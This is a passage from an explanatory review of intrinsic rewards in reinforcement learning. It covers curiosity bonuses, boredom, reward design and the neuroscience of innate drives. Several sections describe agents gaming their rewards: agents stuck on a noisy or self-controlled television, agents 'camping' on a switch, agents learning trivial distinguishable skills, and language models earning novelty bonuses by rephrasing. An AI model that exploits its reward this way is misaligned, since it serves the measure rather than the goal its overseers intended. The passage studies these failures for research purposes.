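2. Another network receives the features of the current screen and the chosen action, and predicts the features of the next screen.
3. The bonus is proportional to the squared distance between the predicted and actual features.

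bonus = (η/2) × ‖predicted features − actual features‖²

Here η is a scaling factor. If the network predicts (2, 1), the actual features are (2, 4), and η is 0.02, then the bonus is 0.01 × 9 = 0.09. The features can leave out the leaves, because leaves do not help the network identify the action.

Pathak and colleagues tested the bonus in a maze based on the game Doom, where the only reward was for finding a vest at least 270 steps away. An ordinary agent never found it, while the curious agent learned to find it every time. When the agents started 350 steps away, the curious agent succeeded in two of three training runs and the ordinary agent in none. The researchers then covered 40% of the screen with random noise in the 270-step version. The curious agent still got a perfect score, but an agent that predicted the raw image did much worse.

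An agent trained to play Super Mario Bros. with a curiosity reward and no task reward got through more than 30% of the first level. It learned to kill or avoid enemies, probably because dying returned it to places it already knew. It never got past a pit that required a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses, so it never saw anything new on the other side.

The agent trained on the first level covered an average distance of 319 on the third level without further training. When the researchers let it continue learning there from curiosity alone, the distance fell to 98. It had reached a point it couldn't pass and had already learned about everything up to that point, so it received almost no reward. Pathak and colleagues compare this loosely to boredom, though the agent lost its skills rather than turning to another activity, as bored people tend to do.

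Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, ran curious agents in 54 environments without task rewards. Agents using features like Pathak's scored higher than a random player in 75% of the 48 Atari games. In Breakout, for example, the player breaks bricks with a ball, and curiosity can raise the score because the remaining pattern becomes less familiar as more bricks are broken. Losing all its lives returns the agent to the full wall, which it already knows well.

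Curiosity helps agents in games partly because designers put new scenery and challenges where they want players to go. It helped less in games where the score had little to do with novelty, and in a few games the curious agent did worse than random play.

### A screen full of noise

Prediction error has a well-known weakness. If the agent finds a television showing random static, it can never predict the next picture, so it never runs out of reward. Suppose its errors in a maze are 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 on successive visits, while its error at the screen is always 0.5:

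| Visit | Error in the maze | Fall in error in the maze | Error at the screen | Fall in error at the screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | – | 0.5 | – |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for error leaves the maze after one visit and stays at the screen forever, because a second visit to the maze would earn it only 0.4 and the screen earns it 0.5. An agent rewarded for the fall in error earns 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 in the maze and nothing at the screen, so it keeps learning about the maze.

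An agent rewarded for its prediction errors can get stuck on randomness even in an ordinary video game. In Montezuma's Revenge, researchers often make the game randomly repeat the player's previous action, so that an agent can't just memorise a sequence of moves. One agent with a prediction-error bonus kept stepping back and forth between two rooms. It couldn't predict whether its next step would take it through the doorway, so it kept earning the bonus there. It scored 400, far below the 2,497 scored by an agent with no bonus.

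Pathak's features remove noise that has nothing to do with the agent's actions, but they are less effective when the agent controls the source of the noise, such as a television with a remote control. Changing the channel is an action, and the new picture is evidence that the agent took it. In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues put a television that the agent could control in a simulated maze, and found that agents could reward themselves by changing the channel without making progress through the maze.

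Random network distillation starts with a neural network whose settings are random and never change. This network turns each screen into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to produce the same list from the same screen. The bonus is the second network's error, which tends to be large for unfamiliar screens and small for familiar ones. The numbers are arbitrary, but they are always the same for a given screen, so the second network has a correct answer to learn. It doesn't have to predict the future, so uncertainty about what comes next no longer earns a bonus. Endless new pictures could still keep the error up for a while, because the second network has to learn how the first one responds to each.

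With this bonus, Burda and colleagues reached an average of 8,152 points in Montezuma's Revenge, above the human average of 4,753. The agent treated curiosity and the game's own rewards differently in two ways:

- **The end of a game.** The value of future novelty continued past the end of a game, so the agent could take risks to see something new. The value of points stopped there. Otherwise the agent could have collected an early reward, died on purpose and collected it again.
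- **The time horizon.** The discount factor was 0.999 for points and 0.99 for novelty. Raising the one for novelty to 0.999 made the agent do worse.

The agent needed a separate value estimate for each kind of reward, much as MaxPain does for reward and pain.

Its behaviour also showed two limits of novelty as a reward. Once it had collected all the points it knew how to get, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull or stood between laser gates. The researchers suggest that such dangerous moments stayed rare in its experience because they were hard to survive. The agent was also bad at long-term planning. To finish the first level, it had to save two keys for the last two doors and give up the immediate points from opening easier ones. The curiosity reward was rarely enough to make it do so.

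### Rewarding progress

As Pathak and colleagues recount, Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of artificial curiosity, proposed in 1991 that agents should be rewarded only for things that are hard to predict but learnable. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and others later developed the same idea for robots and other learning systems. The reward is *learning progress*:

progress = error before learning − error after learning

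This is closer to the boredom of people guessing numbers, who were less bored when their errors were falling faster.

Progress is harder to measure than it appears in the table, because the error at a real screen varies. If the error falls from 0.7 to 0.3, the agent seems to have made progress of 0.4, and if it then returns to 0.7, the agent has lost 0.4. These changes cancel out over time only if the agent counts losses as well as gains. An agent that ignores losses will again collect reward from noise. Comparing averages over many visits gives a steadier measure, but the agent then takes longer to notice that it has stopped learning.

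Another way to measure progress is to test the network on the same observation before and after an update. But if the update used that observation, the network may have memorised one picture of static without learning anything about the next. A fairer test uses a new observation, which takes more computation. In 2017 Pathak and colleagues thought there was no practical way to measure progress in large environments, and a year later Burda and colleagues still thought it took too much computation.

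An agent can also abandon a subject before it starts to make progress. If its errors on a difficult subject would be 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and then 0.4, an agent that expects them to stay at 0.9 will leave before they drop. People also get bored with tasks that are too hard for them, so this may be a problem with any drive based on recent progress.

Rewards for visiting rarely seen states are closely related to rewards for learning progress. Bellemare and colleagues proved that the information a model gains from seeing a state is at most 1/N, where N is the pseudo-count. A bonus of 1/√N is at least that large when N is 1 or more, so it encourages at least as much exploration as a reward for information gain. However, the proof applies to models that learn how often each state occurs, not models that predict what will happen next. Counting also does not solve the noise problem, because a random screen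 can keep producing new states.

### When knowledge loses its value

*Boredom-Driven Curious Learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients* (Yu, Chang and Kanai, 2019) presents an agent in which boredom and curiosity have separate roles. One model, P, predicts the outcome of a particular action. Another, Q, predicts the outcome without the action as input, so it has to learn what the agent usually does. The gap between their predictions measures how much there is to learn from knowing the action. As Q improves, the gap shrinks and the outcome loses its value, which is the agent's version of boredom. The reward is the amount by which the gap shrinks.

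Suppose an agent can walk into any of four rooms, and P always knows which room a given action leads to. At first Q gives each room a probability of 25%, so the gap for room A is log₂(1/0.25) = 2 bits. The agent keeps going into room A:

| Q's probability for room A | Gap for room A (bits) | Reward (fall in the gap) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2 | – |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 95% | 0.07 | 0.25 |

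Room A now gives the agent almost no reward. Q predicts room A so strongly that each of the other rooms has a probability of only 1.7% and a gap of 5.9 bits, so the agent would gain far more by going to one of them. When it does, Q starts to learn the new habit, and boredom builds up again.

The agent has to be rewarded for reducing the gap because, according to the researchers, an agent that simply sought large gaps would settle into a narrow range of behavior.

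They tested the agent in a simulated arena with forces that pulled it towards some places and pushed it away from others. It had 30,000 steps to explore, followed by a period of training on what it had seen. The researchers then measured how well it could predict movement throughout the arena, averaging over 128 runs for each kind of agent:

| Agent | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| Boredom and curiosity | 1.24% |
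| Learning progress | 1.29% |
| Random rewards | 1.63% |
| Random moves | 22.1% |

The difference between the first two was statistically significant but tiny. In the third row, an agent whose rewards were random numbers, unrelated to anything it did, closed about 98% of the gap between random moves and the best agent. Random moves left the agent stuck where the arena pulled it, and almost any reward that made its behaviour more persistent seems to have got it out. The arena contained no randomness, so the experiment doesn't show whether this kind of boredom would get an agent away from a noisy screen.

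### Twenty objectives in a simulated fly

In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (October 2026), Kutscher, Keller and colleagues tested 20 intrinsic objectives in a detailed simulation of a fruit fly's body to see which of them make an agent behave like an animal. Most tests of intrinsic rewards instead measure whether the rewards help an agent explore or score points.

Every tenth of a second, the simulated fly chose one of seven behaviours: walk forward, turn left or right gently or sharply, stop, or groom itself. It trained in arenas with obstacles and smells, with only the intrinsic reward. The researchers then stopped its learning and put it on a simulated ball in the dark, to match an earlier experiment with nine real flies. Activity in one part of those flies' brains had partly predicted whether the next turn would be left or right, 8 to 15 seconds in advance.

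Nine of the 20 objectives failed immediately because, in at least some tests, the simulated flies never turned or turned in only one direction. The best match came from DIAYN, short for "Diversity Is All You Need", which trains an agent to behave in a set of recognisably different ways rather than rewarding surprise or progress. At the start of each episode, the agent receives a random label for a "skill". A separate network predicts the label from what the agent senses, and the reward is higher when the label is easier to predict. The agent is also rewarded for varying its actions within a skill.

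The researchers compared how well they could predict the direction of a turn from internal activity and from earlier movement alone. Guessing would be right 50% of the time:

| | From internal activity | From movement alone |
|---|---|---|
| Real flies | 66.5% | 60.5% |
| DIAYN | 82.1% | 74.7% |
| Never Give Up, a curiosity method | 65.4% | 66.3% |

DIAYN's turns were easier to predict than a real fly's, but the ratio between the two figures was about 1.1 for both. Real flies also differ in how much they favour left or right turns, and DIAYN's skills covered more of this range than those learned with any other objective.

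Some of this match may come from the set-up, because each DIAYN agent kept one skill for a whole 30-minute test, which makes a lasting preference for one side more likely. But an untrained version and another skill-learning method followed the same schedule and varied much less, so the objective must have contributed too. The researchers also used the same training settings for every objective, and some of the nine failures might have behaved better with different settings.

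Kutscher and colleagues suggest that each fly follows one fairly fixed strategy, while the population explores many. If so, evolution may have produced much of the variety in exploration by making individuals different rather than by making each one curious. The evidence comes from nine flies walking on a ball in the dark, so it is a limited test of how flies behave when they can move around freely.

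According to the same study, mice like highly variable sights and sounds even when there is nothing to learn from them, and this preference can grow as the stimuli become familiar. An artificial agent's attraction to a noisy screen may therefore not be purely the result of bad design.

### Other ways to get stuck

*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, September 2026), a research agenda, collects several other ways intrinsic rewards go wrong.

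The problem Belikov calls "camping on a toy" affects agents that seek *empowerment*, roughly the number of different outcomes an agent can reliably bring about. A door that is open or shut gives 1 bit of control and a switch with 16 settings gives 4 bits, so the agent may stand at the switch and flip it forever. A reward for information about the present state has a similar problem with dice, because every throw of a fair die gives log₂ 6 (about 2.6) bits, however often the agent has thrown it.

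Agents can learn skills that are easy to recognise but not useful. A robot might wave its arms in a different pattern for each skill. An agent in a circular arena might assign each skill a slice of the circle and take one small step into that slice, which identifies the skill but leaves most of the arena unexplored. Two agents that seek control over each other might do nothing but exchange random messages and predictable replies.

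Rescaling rewards can hide a loss of curiosity. An agent might earn reward for making its latest episodes different from one another. The designer might then divide each batch of these rewards by its standard deviation, as some developers do with the scores of language models' answers. Trivial differences between episodes then earn as much as large ones, so the agent's behaviour can become narrower without its reward falling.

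Belikov doubts that designers can solve the toy problem inside the agent and proposes changing its surroundings instead. In the proposed experiment, every action uses energy, and an agent low on energy moves weakly and unpredictably. This reduces its control, so an agent that seeks control has a reason to look for food even without a reward for eating. This is an interesting alternative to homeostatic reward, but Belikov has not yet reported results. Belikov's doubt also seems too strong. An agent that seeks learning progress would lose interest in a switch once it could predict every setting, though it might still spend its life on a toy if there were always more to learn from it.

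### Exploration and language models

A language model can help another agent decide what is worth exploring. In a 2025 survey of reward models, Yu and colleagues describe systems in which a model compares descriptions of events and picks the more interesting one, and others in which it suggests goals that suit the agent's situation. The agent earns intrinsic reward for reaching these events or goals. For example, a model trained on a lot of text about games can recognize that opening a door matters more than watching static. Because the agent's curiosity depends on the model's judgement, the model's mistakes also affect what the agent explores.

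Language models also have an exploration problem of their own, because reinforcement learning can narrow the range of answers they give. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 60% of the time and by method B 30% of the time, and gets it wrong 10% of the time. Both methods earn 1, so the average score is 0.9. In the simplest form of the training algorithm, the push towards each kind of answer is its probability times its score above the average:

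- Method A: 0.6 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.06
- Method B: 0.3 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.03
- Wrong answers: 0.1 × (0 − 0.9) = −0.09

Training reinforces method A twice as much as method B, although B is just as good, so the model increasingly uses the method it already used more often. Chance adds to this imbalance. If the model uses a third method 5% of the time and writes eight answers per question, that method will be missing from about two thirds of the groups of answers. Whenever training makes the other answers more probable, the third method becomes even rarer.

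The loss may not show if the model gets only one attempt at each question, but it matters on a hard problem that can only be solved by a method the model rarely uses. If the model uses that method in 2% of attempts, it has an 87% chance of finding the solution in 100 attempts. If training reduces that rate to 0.1%, the chance drops to under 10%.

A count bonus can counteract this. Suppose six of eight answers use method A, two use method B, and all are correct, so each scores 1. Adding 0.2/√N to each score, where N is the number of answers using the same method, gives 1.08 for A and 1.14 for B. After the algorithm subtracts the group's average, the scores are about −0.015 and +0.045, so training favours the rarer method.

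The same bonus can do harm when every answer is wrong. Suppose seven answers are identical and the eighth is different, so that only the bonus separates their scores. If the algorithm also divides by the standard deviation, the eighth answer gets an adjusted score of 2.65, however small the bonus was. A single correct answer among seven wrong ones would have got the same score. A designer can avoid this by giving the bonus only to correct answers, but then the bonus doesn't help on problems the model has never solved.

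The designer must also decide when two answers count as different. If the bonus depends on wording, the model can earn it by repeatedly rephrasing one method. A bonus for text that is hard to predict has the same problem as with the noisy screen, because random words are also hard to predict.

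## Where innate drives come from, and how designers choose reward functions

A designer who gives an agent a novelty bonus has to decide what counts as new. Animals got their reward functions from evolution rather than from a designer. Evolution works through genes, which have to specify what is rewarding before the brain has learned anything about the world. It's fairly easy to see how genes could make sugar pleasant, but much harder to see how they could make it pleasant to hear that a friend has passed an exam.

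### A learner and its teacher in one brain

Steven Byrnes, in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), builds on his earlier proposal that the brain has two parts. The *learning subsystem* includes the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, and starts life with more or less random connections that experience adjusts. The *steering subsystem* is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes specify its circuits, which run reflexes and supply the rewards and other signals that train the learning subsystem.

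Squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to deceive each other, although the learning parts of their brains have much the same structure. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* attributes the difference to steering, the inborn signals that tell each species what to attend to and find rewarding.

Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, adopt Byrnes's division but reject the old story of a primitive "reptilian brain" underneath a rational one. The ancestor of all vertebrates already had both of Byrnes's subsystems, and even fruit flies have a learning centre, the mushroom body. Chen and Macosko also count compassion and curiosity as innate drives, like hunger. The steering subsystem can change during life, for example at puberty or when an animal gains fat or social rank, but they compare this to updating the variables in a program whose rules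 stay the same.

The steering subsystem needs its own sensory processing. Genes can't wire a fear reaction to the cortical cells that represent spiders, because learning determines which cells those will be, and the outcome can't be predicted. The brainstem therefore has a separate visual area, the superior colliculus, which responds to simple patterns of shape and movement. This detector is crude, so it may react to a harmless centipede and miss a venomous spider that is sitting still.

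### What the cell atlases show

If genes specify the steering subsystem in detail, while experience mostly shapes the learning subsystem, the two should differ at the cellular level. Neuroscientists long expected the cortex to have the most varied cells because it supports the most complex thinking. A 2004 estimate put the number of cortical cell types at up to 1,000.

Since 2023, several groups have mapped the whole mouse brain by sorting cells by which genes they use. Chen and Macosko, who worked on one of these atlases, report that the greatest variety of cell types is deep in the brain, in the hypothalamus, thalamus, brainstem and pallidum (part of the basal ganglia). The cortex, striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum hold most of the neurons, but their cell types are largely the same from one area to the next.

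Chen and Macosko describe the difference with a power law:

number of cell types = c × (number of neurons)ᵏ

They put the exponent k below 1 for the learning subsystem and above 1 for the steering subsystem. If k were 0.2 in one region and 1.2 in another, for example, ten times as many neurons would go with about 1.6 times as many neuron types in the first region and about 16 times as many in the second. The second pattern can't continue indefinitely, since there would eventually be more types than neurons.

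They compare the learning subsystem to an artificial neural network, which developers often improve by adding more of the same units. This might explain how the human cortex could, by their account, double in size relative to the chimpanzee's in only six million years, mostly by making more copies of existing cells. The steering subsystem is more like tax software, with separate code for every special case.

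The atlases are good evidence that genes specify the deep regions in more detail. They are much weaker evidence that this detail amounts to a reward function, as two of Chen and Macosko's own examples show. The retina has dozens of specialised cell types, which process images rather than produce rewards. Swallowing could well need special cells, because its brainstem circuit has to coordinate dozens of muscles with breathing, but it is a reflex. The thalamus doesn't fit neatly either, since it is among the most varied regions, yet Chen and Macosko list it in neither subsystem.

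Experiments that activate cells are more direct. Researchers have produced thirst, itching, nausea and a state resembling loneliness in rodents by stimulating particular groups of cells. Electrical stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus in human patients has caused despair, shame and extreme generosity. To establish that such cells belong to the reward function, researchers would also have to show that animals learn to seek or avoid whatever activates them.

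The atlases are also not a fully independent test of Byrnes's theory, because the interpretation of their cell counts, though not the counts themselves, depends on it. Chen and Macosko credit Byrnes with the idea of the two subsystems and with help in writing the review.

### How a fixed circuit can reward a friend's happiness

The steering subsystem has no concept of a friend, an exam or a compliment. The cortex learns these concepts, and the circuits below it receive them as unlabelled patterns of activity. Cognitive scientists use the term *symbol grounding problem* for the difficulty of connecting such patterns to what they represent.

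Byrnes's answer is partly that small learning circuits predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. Suppose a spider runs across the floor and the brainstem sets the heart racing. A predictor receives signals from all over the cortex and strengthens those that were active just beforehand, including the ones for "spider". Later, the predictor can trigger the same response at the mere thought of a spider, such as when someone says there's one on your back, even though the inborn rule hasn't changed.

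A crude detector can get such learning started. Asterisk describes a 2012 computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman that began with only a simple cue for one object moving another. Whatever caused the movement was usually a hand, so the model learned to recognise hands. With a face detector, it could then work out where people were looking, because people tend to look at what their hands are doing.

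Other people's feelings are harder, because no sense organ detects them. Byrnes proposes a mechanism that would work roughly as follows when Maya sees her friend Tom wince:

1. Tom's face and voice set off inborn detectors in Maya's brainstem, which switch on a signal meaning "this is about another person".
2. For a fraction of a second, this signal draws her attention to Tom and away from the sensations of her own body.
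3. Her cortex has learned a model of feelings, which her own sensations usually keep in line. Without them, it settles on the feeling that best fits what she is seeing, which is pain.
4. A predictor that learned from Maya's own pains now signals displeasure.
5. The steering subsystem receives "another person" and "displeasure" together, and its fixed wiring treats the combination as displeasure in someone else.

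The predictor must learn only while Maya is attending to her own body. Otherwise it would receive a correction every time Tom winced and Maya felt fine, and would soon stop responding to other people's pain.

A further circuit would turn the result into reward. In simplified form:

reward = friend or enemy × importance × the other person's pleasure

If Tom is a friend (+1), the encounter has an importance of 1, and his displeasure is −3, then Maya's reward is −3. If he were an enemy (−1), her reward would be +3, and she would enjoy his pain. If he were also her boss, the importance might be 2, which would double the reward in either case. Byrnes calls this the "compassion / spite circuit". It doesn't guarantee that Maya will help Tom, since she could also end the unpleasant signal by thinking about something else.

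Byrnes argues that the same circuit makes people want to be liked. It responds most strongly when somebody looks at Maya or says hello, and at those moments the other person is usually thinking about her. She therefore learns to find it rewarding when people feel pleased while thinking about her. Someone whose circuit responds mainly to direct eye contact would care a great deal about approval, while someone whose circuit responds to every distant voice might be motivated more by compassion.

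Most of this is conjecture, and Byrnes is more confident in some parts than others. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* he is very confident about the two subsystems, the inborn detectors and the predictors. He is fairly confident that the brain reads other people's feelings by briefly ignoring its own body. He calls the particular social circuits speculative and "oversimplified at best". He doesn't know which cells carry the "another person" signal, though he would look first in the hypothalamus. An experimenter could find the face detector, trace its outputs and test them one by one.

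Animal studies are consistent with the proposal but don't rule out other explanations. Rats will choose the arm of a maze that benefits another rat, and will free a trapped rat if they are on friendly terms with it. Byrnes concedes that a simpler rule, such as an inborn liking for the squeaks of a happy rat, could explain this. Some psychologists think that even catching another person's mood is something children learn through social contact. Byrnes's account partly allows for this, because its predictors also learn, and only the "another person" signal and the rule that turns it into reward have to be inborn.

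The general design has better support than the social circuits. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which send signals to different compartments of the mushroom body, as expected if many predictors learn from separate signals. In mice, Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard has identified circuits in the hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and increase social contact after a reunion.

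### Does the brain have a reward function at all?

Some neuroscientists object to calling the brain a reinforcement learner. In a comment on *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes summarises an argument with one of them, Eli Sennesh, who dislikes two implications of the term. One is that reward is in the environment, when the brain has to construct it from internal signals. The other is that the brain maximises a sum of future rewards with a single, steady discount factor.

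Byrnes accepts that reward is internal, so the first disagreement is mostly about words. He says he could satisfy Sennesh by talking about the brain's "Bellman-solving system", named after the Bellman equation, which links the values of neighbouring squares in the maze. The second disagreement is factual, and the evidence that dopamine cells may each have their own discount factor supports Sennesh.

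Byrnes prefers the broad definition from psychology. The same discussion cites an experiment on two insect legs with no brain attached. One leg received a shock whenever it hung low enough to touch salt water, and the other received the same shocks whatever its position. Afterwards, the first leg lifted itself out of danger more often. A definition broad enough to include a severed leg is easy to defend, but it does little to establish whether a brain has anything like a designer's reward function.

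In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield raise a deeper objection, which they call the "reward paradox". Nature doesn't award points as a video game does, and animals have no special channel for sensing reward. An animal senses things like the taste of an apple or the warmth of an embrace, and has to work out what they are worth. Juechems and Summerfield accept that evolution built in the value of food and rest, but doubt that this can explain why a hamburger appeals less to a committed vegetarian or to someone nervous about an exam.

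They suggest that people learn new targets in addition to the inborn ones for hunger and temperature. Someone might have a target for savings, fitness or moral worth, and find getting closer to it rewarding. This is the homeostatic reward of Keramati and Gutkin with learned targets, and it explains why people work hard to finish a puzzle or climb a mountain. It also fits the fact that people can store money and food for later, whereas points in a standard reinforcement-learning program vanish as soon as the program receives them.

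If people do learn such targets, part of their reward function is not inborn. But something must then determine why a person acquires a target for savings and not for the number of bricks in the house. Byrnes could reply that money and moral worth matter because they lead to food, safety and approval, which inborn circuits do reward. Neither side has an experiment that separates a learned target from a learned value. One test might be whether the target still motivates people after it has stopped leading to anything else. Psychologists used the same approach to test whether curiosity was learned.

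### The best reward for a limited agent

Designers usually choose rewards by hand, without millions of years of selection to draw on. When OpenAI trained agents to play the team video game Dota 2, people who knew the game well defined the reward as a sum of several game signals, weighted by how important each seemed. An agent that OpenAI trained only on wins and losses learned about ten times more slowly, and its progress stalled for a while halfway through.

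Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned the choice of reward into a problem with a definite answer. The designer scores the agent's whole life by an objective reward, F, while the agent learns from a subjective reward, R, which may be different. The best reward function is the one that produces the highest-scoring lives:

R* = the R that maximises the average of F over the lives of agents that learn from R

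In the experiment with boxes described earlier, F counted only meals, but the best R also rewarded opening boxes. An agent rewarded only for eating learns nothing from opening a box until it has eaten, and even then the credit has to pass back one step at a time. With a reward of 0.3 for opening and a learning rate of 0.5, the estimate for opening a box rises to 0.15 the first time the agent opens one. If the reward for opening were too large, the agent might keep opening boxes and never eat. The search would discard that reward function because it scores each one by meals eaten.

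Sorg, Singh and Lewis argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that such rewards help because they make up for the agent's limitations. In a simple example, a T-shaped maze has a crumb worth 1 two steps to the left and cheese worth 2 five steps to the right. Each run ends when the agent eats, and the designer counts the cheese eaten over 100 runs.

An agent that can plan only two steps ahead sees the crumb but not the larger piece of cheese, so it turns left every time and scores 100. Suppose the designer adds a reward of 0.6 for every step towards the larger piece. Two steps to the right are then worth 1.2, more than the crumb, so the agent turns right. The same comparison keeps it moving until it can see the larger piece, and it scores 200. An agent that could plan five steps ahead would score 200 without the extra reward.

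The best reward function therefore depends on the agent as well as the task. An agent with unlimited foresight and perfect knowledge could do no better than pursue the designer's objective directly. Every animal learns slowly and plans badly compared with such an agent, which is a reason to expect animals to have drives for things that are only means to survival, such as play. For the same reason, a drive copied from an animal may not suit a machine with different limitations. The extra 0.6 also helps only while the cheese stays on the right. If somebody removed the cheese, the short-sighted agent would keep walking down an empty arm.

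### Letting a program find the reward

The simplest way to find a good reward function is to try them all, but the computation required grows quickly. With three adjustable weights and ten settings for each, there are 1,000 candidates. If each one needs 20 simulated lives to average out luck, the search takes 20,000 simulated lives, and a fourth weight would make it 200,000.

Genetic programming is a shortcut for finding reward functions, modelled on evolution. It starts with random reward functions written as small programs, keeps those whose agents do best, and alters and recombines them to produce the next generation. In 2010 researchers reported promising early results in a simulated world where an agent had to deal with hunger and thirst. They scored each reward function across many versions of the world, so the ones they kept had to capture what the versions had in common.

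A faster method, gradient ascent, estimates how a small change to each weight would affect the objective, then moves all the weights in the helpful direction. In three small simulated worlds, it turned random reward functions into ones that were competitive with hand-written rewards and with those found by exhaustive search. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) made the adjustments during the agent's single lifetime and gave a formal guarantee of convergence. Evolution, by contrast, changes animals' drives only between generations.

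Later work on *meta-learning*, or learning how to learn, uses the same two levels with neural networks. An inner loop trains the agent on a reward, and an outer loop adjusts the reward according to how well the agent has learned. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, explains that the outer loop usually has to optimize some measure of real performance. If it only had to maximize the agent's reward, it could give every action the maximum reward. A reward function learned this way can store knowledge that many tasks share, such as the fact that doors usually lead somewhere, so the agent need not rediscover it in each task.

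A language model can speed up the search by writing the reward function as code. To get a simulated robot to open a drawer, for example, it might write a function that penalizes the distance between hand and handle and rewards each centimetre the drawer moves. If the trained robot just rests its hand on the handle, the designer or another program reports this, and the model rewrites the code to give more weight to pulling. Genetic programming would have to find that change by chance, while a language model was trained on a lot of text about drawers and robots. Somebody still has to train an agent to test each version, which remains most of the work.

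Developers also use language models to produce the reward directly. One model scores another's answers against written principles, so the principles and the model's interpretation of them together serve as the reward function. The principles can mention honesty or kindness without anyone defining them in code, because the scoring model already has those concepts. The steering subsystem lacks this advantage. In Byrnes's account, predictors supply the concepts instead.

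All these methods automate the choice of R, but people still have to choose F. In the drawer example, F is a test of whether the drawer is open, and in the boxes experiment it was a count of meals. When the designer can't write an F that measures the intended goal, a better search will only find an R that scores higher on the wrong measure.

### Agents that set their own goals

Gershman asks whether an agent could choose its own objectives, as people do when they take up the violin or try to visit more pubs than anyone else. In this proposal, the agent picks a goal and gives itself a reward of 1 for reaching it and 0 for everything else. A *subjective function* ranks the possible goals, and the ranking depends on both the agent's state and the world.

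Ranking goals by their value would not work well, because the agent would choose the nearest easy goal over and over again. Gershman suggests ranking them by *expected prediction error*, the discounted sum of the temporal-difference errors the agent will meet on the way:

U = δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + …

Each error contains the estimate for the next state with a plus sign, and the following error contains the same estimate with a minus sign. If the estimates stay fixed during the calculation, they all cancel except the first:

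U = true value − estimated value

Here the true value is what the agent's behaviour would actually earn. The agent is therefore drawn to goals that will turn out better than it thinks:

| Goal | True value | Estimated value | Expected prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already mastered | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Within reach but unfamiliar | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overrated | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 |

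The agent chooses the unfamiliar goal. With practice, its estimate of the goal's value rises towards the true value, the expected error shrinks to zero and the agent moves on. This resembles boredom and the learning-progress rewards for curious agents. Those rewards usually depend on the size of errors in predicting the world, whereas Gershman's depends on whether outcomes are better or worse than expected, so the agent avoids goals that are likely to turn out worse than it expects.

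Once the agent has chosen a goal, the rule doesn't distort its choice of route. The estimate at the start is the same for every route, so the route with the largest expected error also has the highest value. Gershman sees a similar pattern in children's play. When experimenters asked four- and five-year-olds to fetch a pencil from a wall, most took one they could easily reach. When the experimenters suggested making it a game, the children tended to choose pencils they had to jump for, which was a less efficient goal, but they pursued it sensibly.

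The rule also suggests why animals sometimes give up rewards for useless information and people sometimes refuse useful information. An agent that underestimates its prospects should seek information, because it can expect good news, while one that overestimates them should avoid it. People at risk of Huntington's disease, for example, tend to underestimate that risk and avoid the genetic test. Pigeons will accept half as much food in exchange for a light that signals whether food is coming, which Gershman explains by supposing that they are too pessimistic. But almost any choice fits this explanation if one can decide afterwards whether the animal was an optimist or a pessimist, so a proper test would have to measure the estimates first.

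A harder mathematical problem is that an agent that knew its estimate for a goal was too low could simply raise it, which would eliminate the expected error. To choose goals in this way, the agent must either know that it is probably underrating a goal without knowing by how much, or correct its estimates more slowly than it forms hunches about them. Gershman's calculation holds the estimates fixed, which allows for the second possibility but leaves open how an agent would acquire the hunches.

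Agents that choose their own rewards might also choose to find everything wonderful. Gershman's rule gives some protection, because if every state were equally rewarding the agent would soon expect it, and the error would fall to zero. Another trick would be to keep expectations permanently low so that everything comes as a pleasant surprise. Gershman replies that slow learning would make the agent perform worse, and adds a second version of the rule that gives some weight to plain value:

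αV + (1 − α)U

With α at 0.2, the mastered goal in the table scores 0.18 and the unfamiliar one 0.44, so the agent still prefers to learn. The reply is convincing if low expectations also make the agent act badly. It is less convincing if the agent learns what to do separately from what to expect, because it could then act well and still exceed its low expectations every time.

Gershman presents this as a theory that still needs a practical algorithm, and doesn't yet know which settings would work or whether the method can handle a very large number of possible goals. He also notes that such an agent, like a hungry animal, can be described as having a single fixed reward function. The agent can choose the violin or the pubs, but evolution or a designer still has to supply the rule for choosing.

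## When the learner exploits its own reward signal

Animals can rarely set their own rewards, because the circuits that produce reward are inside the skull and respond to signals from the senses and the blood. In the early 1950s, an experimenter gave a rat a way to activate these circuits directly.

### A wire into the brain

The psychologist James Olds put a wire into a rat's brain and gave it half a second of current whenever it walked into one corner of its enclosure. As he recalls in *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*, the rat left after the first pulse, circled and came back. It came back sooner after the second, and after the third it stayed. Olds and his colleague Peter Milner then let rats deliver the current themselves by pressing a lever, and published the results in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954). *The Convergence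 Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* reports that an X-ray suggested the first rat's wire ended in or near the septal area, towards the front of the brain, but that nobody ever confirmed the location.

Many psychologists then believed that all reward was relief from some discomfort, such as hunger, which implied that electrically exciting the brain should be unpleasant. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reports a test of 76 sites in rats' brains. Rats worked to stimulate 36 of them and avoided stimulation at only 11. At the best sites they pressed the lever up to 7,000 times an hour, whereas a rat that got nothing for pressing soon slowed to about five presses an hour.

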